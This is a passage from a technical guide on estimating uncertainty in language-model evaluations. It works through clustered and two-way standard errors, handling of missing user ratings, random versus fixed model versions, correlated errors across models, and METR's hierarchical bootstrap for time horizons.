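Repeated answers to one prompt are easy to recognise as a cluster, so the main decision is how many to collect. In an example from Miller, a model's success rate varies between questions and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The variance of these rates is 1/12. A single answer to a question with success rate $x$ has variance $x(1-x)$, which averages 1/6 over the questions. With $n$ questions and $K$ answers to each, the variance of the mean score is

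$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{12}+\frac{1}{6K}\right)=\frac{1}{4n}\times\frac{1+2/K}{3}.$$

With one answer per question it is $1/4n$, so the last fraction is the effect of repetition.

| Answers per question | Variance relative to one answer per question | Variance relative to the same number of answers, all to different questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 67% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 50% | 2 |
| 10 | 40% | 4 |
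| Unlimited | 33% | – |

A second answer to each question removes a third of the variance, and further answers can remove at most another third. The rest comes from the choice of questions. The last column is also the design effect, so pooling ten answers per question as if they were independent would give half the correct standard error. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question, then calculating the standard error from those averages.

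New questions always reduce the variance more than repeated answers do, but they may cost more. If a new question costs $c$ times as much as an answer, the most precise test for a given budget has

$$K=\sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

answers per question, where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between answers to one question and $\sigma_b^2$ the variance between questions. In Miller's example the ratio of the variances is 2, so ten answers per question would be best if a question cost 50 times as much as an answer. When the questions already exist, repetition is usually wasteful. On the MMLU exam, according to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that spent the same budget on more questions and varied prompts.

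Repeated attempts at METR's tasks are even more alike than those in Miller's example. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems. In 83 percent of cases, all of a system's attempts at a task had the same outcome. If the attempts had been independent, with success rates predicted from task length, the figure would have been about 60 percent.

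Miller advises against removing the randomness in a model's answers by lowering its *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, because this changes the behaviour under test. Suppose the questions are true-or-false and the success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every rate becomes 0 or 1. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which cancels the whole benefit of removing the randomness. If the rates instead run from one third to 1, the average score also rises, from 67 to 75 percent. When the model answers in a single word, it is better to use the probability it assigns to the correct word, which is as precise as averaging an unlimited number of repeated answers.

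### Users who don't rate the answers

Some evaluators collect scores from users. Each user's scores form a cluster because one person's questions and ratings tend to be similar. Users also leave many answers unrated, and the missing ratings may differ from the recorded ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are about cooking, with a mean severity of 1, and half are about medicine, with a mean of 5. If users rate 80 percent of the cooking answers and 20 percent of the medical ones, the observed mean is 1.8, although the true mean is 3.

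Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, study an estimate that corrects for this:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_g\sum_i\left[\hat\mu_{gi}+\frac{R_{gi}\,(y_{gi}-\hat\mu_{gi})}{\hat\pi_{gi}}\right].$$

Here $\hat\mu_{gi}$ is a prediction of the rating user $g$ would give answer $i$, and $\hat\pi_{gi}$ is the estimated probability that the user rates it. The indicator $R_{gi}$ is 1 if the user rated the answer and 0 otherwise. The formula starts from the predictions and corrects them using the errors on the observed ratings, with more weight on the kinds of answers that users seldom rate. This estimator is *doubly robust*, which means it gives the right mean with enough data if either the predictions or the probabilities are right.

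The evaluator calculates the standard error by treating the bracketed quantity as the score and applying the usual clustered formula, which sums within each user before squaring. The result weights each question equally, so users who ask more questions count for more.

The researchers tried the method on 81,937 messages from 9,808 conversation trees in the OpenAssistant data set, treating each tree as a cluster. They deleted some ratings by a known rule, so they could compare the estimates with the true averages. Estimates from the remaining ratings alone were biased, and their intervals missed the true averages. For humour ratings, the corrected estimate's interval contained the true average only when it accounted for the clusters. One case is weak evidence, but in separate simulations, too, only the intervals that accounted for clusters had the stated 95 percent coverage.

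This assumes that the recorded information explains who leaves a rating. If users complain mainly when an answer has harmed them, and nothing else in the data reveals the harm, the formula can't recover the true mean. Earlier messages in a conversation may affect whether a user rates the next answer, so Zeng and colleagues recommend including a summary of those messages in both predictions.

### When every version answers every prompt

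Repeated answers are *nested* in prompts, and prompts are nested in families, because each answer belongs to only one prompt and each prompt to only one family. Model versions and families are *crossed* if every version answers prompts from every family. A red team that combines each of 20 harmful requests with each of ten tricks also gets crossed data. Two of these prompts can share a request or a trick, and no division into separate clusters captures both kinds of relation.

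A score in crossed data is the sum of an overall mean and four deviations:

$$y_{fvk}=\mu+a_f+b_v+c_{fv}+e_{fvk}.$$

The term $a_f$ makes family $f$ harder or easier for every version, and $b_v$ makes version $v$ better or worse on every family. The *interaction* $c_{fv}$ is a weakness or strength of one version on one family, and $e_{fvk}$ is the randomness of a single answer. With $F$ families, $V$ versions and $K$ answers for each combination, the mean has variance

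$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma_F^2}{F}+\frac{\sigma_V^2}{V}+\frac{\sigma_{FV}^2}{FV}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{FVK}.$$

Suppose four versions each give five answers in each of 50 families, for 1,000 scores in total.

| Source | Variance | Divided by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.04 | 50 | 0.0008 |
| Version | 0.01 | 4 | 0.0025 |
| Interaction | 0.02 | 200 | 0.0001 |
| Answer | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.0001 |
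| **Total** | **0.17** | | **0.0035** |

The standard error is the square root of 0.0035, or 0.059. Treating all 1,000 scores as independent gives √(0.17/1,000) = 0.013, which is less than a quarter as large. If the claim is only about these four versions, the choice of versions adds no error, and the standard error falls to 0.032.

Model versions have the smallest variance but contribute the most to the standard error, because there are only four of them. Even with unlimited prompt families and answers, the standard error for a conclusion about versions in general couldn't fall below 0.05.

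The same reasoning applies when several language models act as judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) separates the variances for systems, test items, judges and repeated runs. It also separates out the variance from a judge's tendency to favour a particular system, which more test items cannot average out. The paper uses three runs per combination, because with a single run an evaluator can't separate a true interaction from the randomness of the answers. A single run doesn't invalidate the standard error of the mean, but the evaluator can't tell whether more runs would help.

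### Whether model versions are a sample

The standard errors of 0.059 and 0.032 measure uncertainty about different quantities. Statisticians call the model versions *random* if they are treated as a sample from a wider population, and *fixed* if the claim is only about those versions.

The argument for treating model versions as random is strongest when the claim is general. Someone who tests four models and concludes that language models are prone to flattery is making a claim about models they didn't test. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which compares scores that seven providers' models gave to the same material, treats the providers as draws from a wider population for this reason. If the versions were treated as fixed, a thousand more prompts could make the conclusion look almost certain even though it rested on only a few models.

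Model versions, however, are not a random sample, and there are seldom enough of them to estimate how much they vary. With four independent versions, an estimated standard deviation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value from about 0.06 to 0.37. An approximate correction for so few versions raises the multiplier for the 95 percent interval from 1.96 to about 2.6. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends comparing models item by item, partly so that the inference is based on many independent items instead of a few models.

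Successive versions also tend to follow a trend. If the failure rates of four versions are 34, 26, 18 and 10 percent, the variance between them is about 0.01, the same as in the example above. A random-effects analysis would treat this steady improvement as chance variation around a mean of 22 percent. Continuing the trend would put the next version at 2 percent. The trend may not continue, but 22 percent is more than double the current version's rate and is probably a poor estimate for the next version.

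For a release decision, an evaluator should treat model versions as fixed effects and report a separate result for each. To describe progress, the evaluator can fit a trend over release dates. Treating versions as random effects makes more sense for a claim about language models in general, and only if the test includes a fairly large number of models from different developers.

Some published studies treat the models as fixed, and others treat them as random. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) compares particular search models on 30 data sets, so it treats the models as fixed and the data sets and queries as random. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) treats seven language models as random in a study of 15 multilingual benchmarks. Differences between models explained 67 percent of the variance on tests of knowledge and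 understanding. On reasoning tests, the largest share, 46 percent, came from the interaction between model and benchmark, so a model's average over the reasoning benchmarks is a poor guide to its score on any one of them. The seven models come from only four developers, three of which supplied two each, so it is doubtful that they are independent draws.

### Errors that models share

Models from different developers are not independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97 percent of the time, and a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, did so over 99 percent of the time. Agreement on errors was higher between more accurate models, so it may grow as models improve.

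*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions. At that correlation, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. But the figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because when an unlikely event happens, even forecasters who reasoned independently will all have been wrong in the same direction.

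The crossed formula already accounts for some of this. A prompt that every model fails contributes to the family variance, which the formula divides by the number of families, not the number of model versions. Adding models therefore can't compensate for a narrow set of prompts.

The formula doesn't account for correlation between the versions' overall levels. If the four versions' levels had a correlation of 0.5 because of shared training, the standard error in the example would be 0.085 instead of 0.059. This correlation couldn't be estimated from the scores, because shared training moves all four versions together and doesn't change the differences between them.

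### Two-way clustering and cross-classified models

*Two-way clustering* extends the clustered standard error to crossed data. The evaluator calculates the variance of the mean three times, clustering by family, by version, and by each combination of the two. The first two are added and the third subtracted, because pairs of scores that share both a family and a version would otherwise count twice:

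$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{two-way}}=\operatorname{Var}_{\text{family}}+\operatorname{Var}_{\text{version}}-\operatorname{Var}_{\text{family and version}}.$$

With the variances of the example, this is 0.00105 + 0.00290 − 0.00045 = 0.0035, the same as before. The method doesn't require estimating each variance separately or assuming that the deviations are normal, but it does require many clusters of both kinds. With only four versions, using residuals from the sample's own mean makes the version part about a quarter too small on average. In small samples, the subtraction can also produce a negative variance. Two-way clustering therefore suits a test with 50 requests and 40 tricks better than one with 50 requests and four versions.

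A *cross-classified model* is a mixed model that estimates a separate variance for each source of variation. In *Towards Robust Comparisons of NLP Models*, Sanchez Carmona, Jiang and Dong (2025) fitted one to 5,154 scores from three biomedical language models and a baseline, tested on 13 data sets under different training settings. The estimated variance was 9.8 between models, 70.9 between data sets and 19.8 for their interaction. After adjustment for data sets and training settings, the best two models differed by 0.33 points, compared with 2.23 on the public leaderboard.

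The interaction is another reason for caution. Its variance of 19.8 alone gives the difference between two models on 13 data sets a standard error of about 1.7 points, or √(2 × 19.8/13). If the claim extends to other biomedical data sets, even the leaderboard's gap of 2.23 points is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. The variance between models is also uncertain because it comes from only four models, and the researchers say the approach is better suited to comparing several models.

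### METR's bootstrap over families, tasks and attempts

METR reports each AI system's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the system completes with 50% probability. It calculates confidence intervals with a *hierarchical bootstrap*. Each repetition draws task families with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and METR re-estimates the time horizon from the new sample. The system stays fixed, which is appropriate because each interval describes one system.

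A bootstrap that redraws only whole families already includes the chance variation within them, because that variation affects the family results. Redrawing tasks and attempts as well counts some of that variation twice, which slightly overstates the uncertainty. For one version in the crossed example, with 50 families and five answers in each, the correct standard error is 0.040 and a bootstrap of families and answers gives about 0.044. Redrawing only attempts would be far worse, because it leaves out the variation from the choice of tasks.

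The highest level that a bootstrap redraws determines what its interval applies to. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a method similar to METR's for AI agents that operate computer programs. This method redraws scenarios, settings and attempts within each program but keeps the programs fixed, so its intervals apply only to those programs. METR's method redraws the task families, so its intervals can apply to other families of similar tasks.

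METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family with one task. This is a compromise between question weighting and cluster weighting. On the red-team data it would give a mean severity of 2.5, between the 2.0 and 3.1 that those two methods give. It limits the influence of large families, but it is hard to say which population of tasks the result describes.

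A bootstrap can't correct an unsuitable formula, because it applies the same formula to every sample. METR's formula assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI systems. When they replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, the estimates for some systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes moved outside METR's 95 percent intervals.
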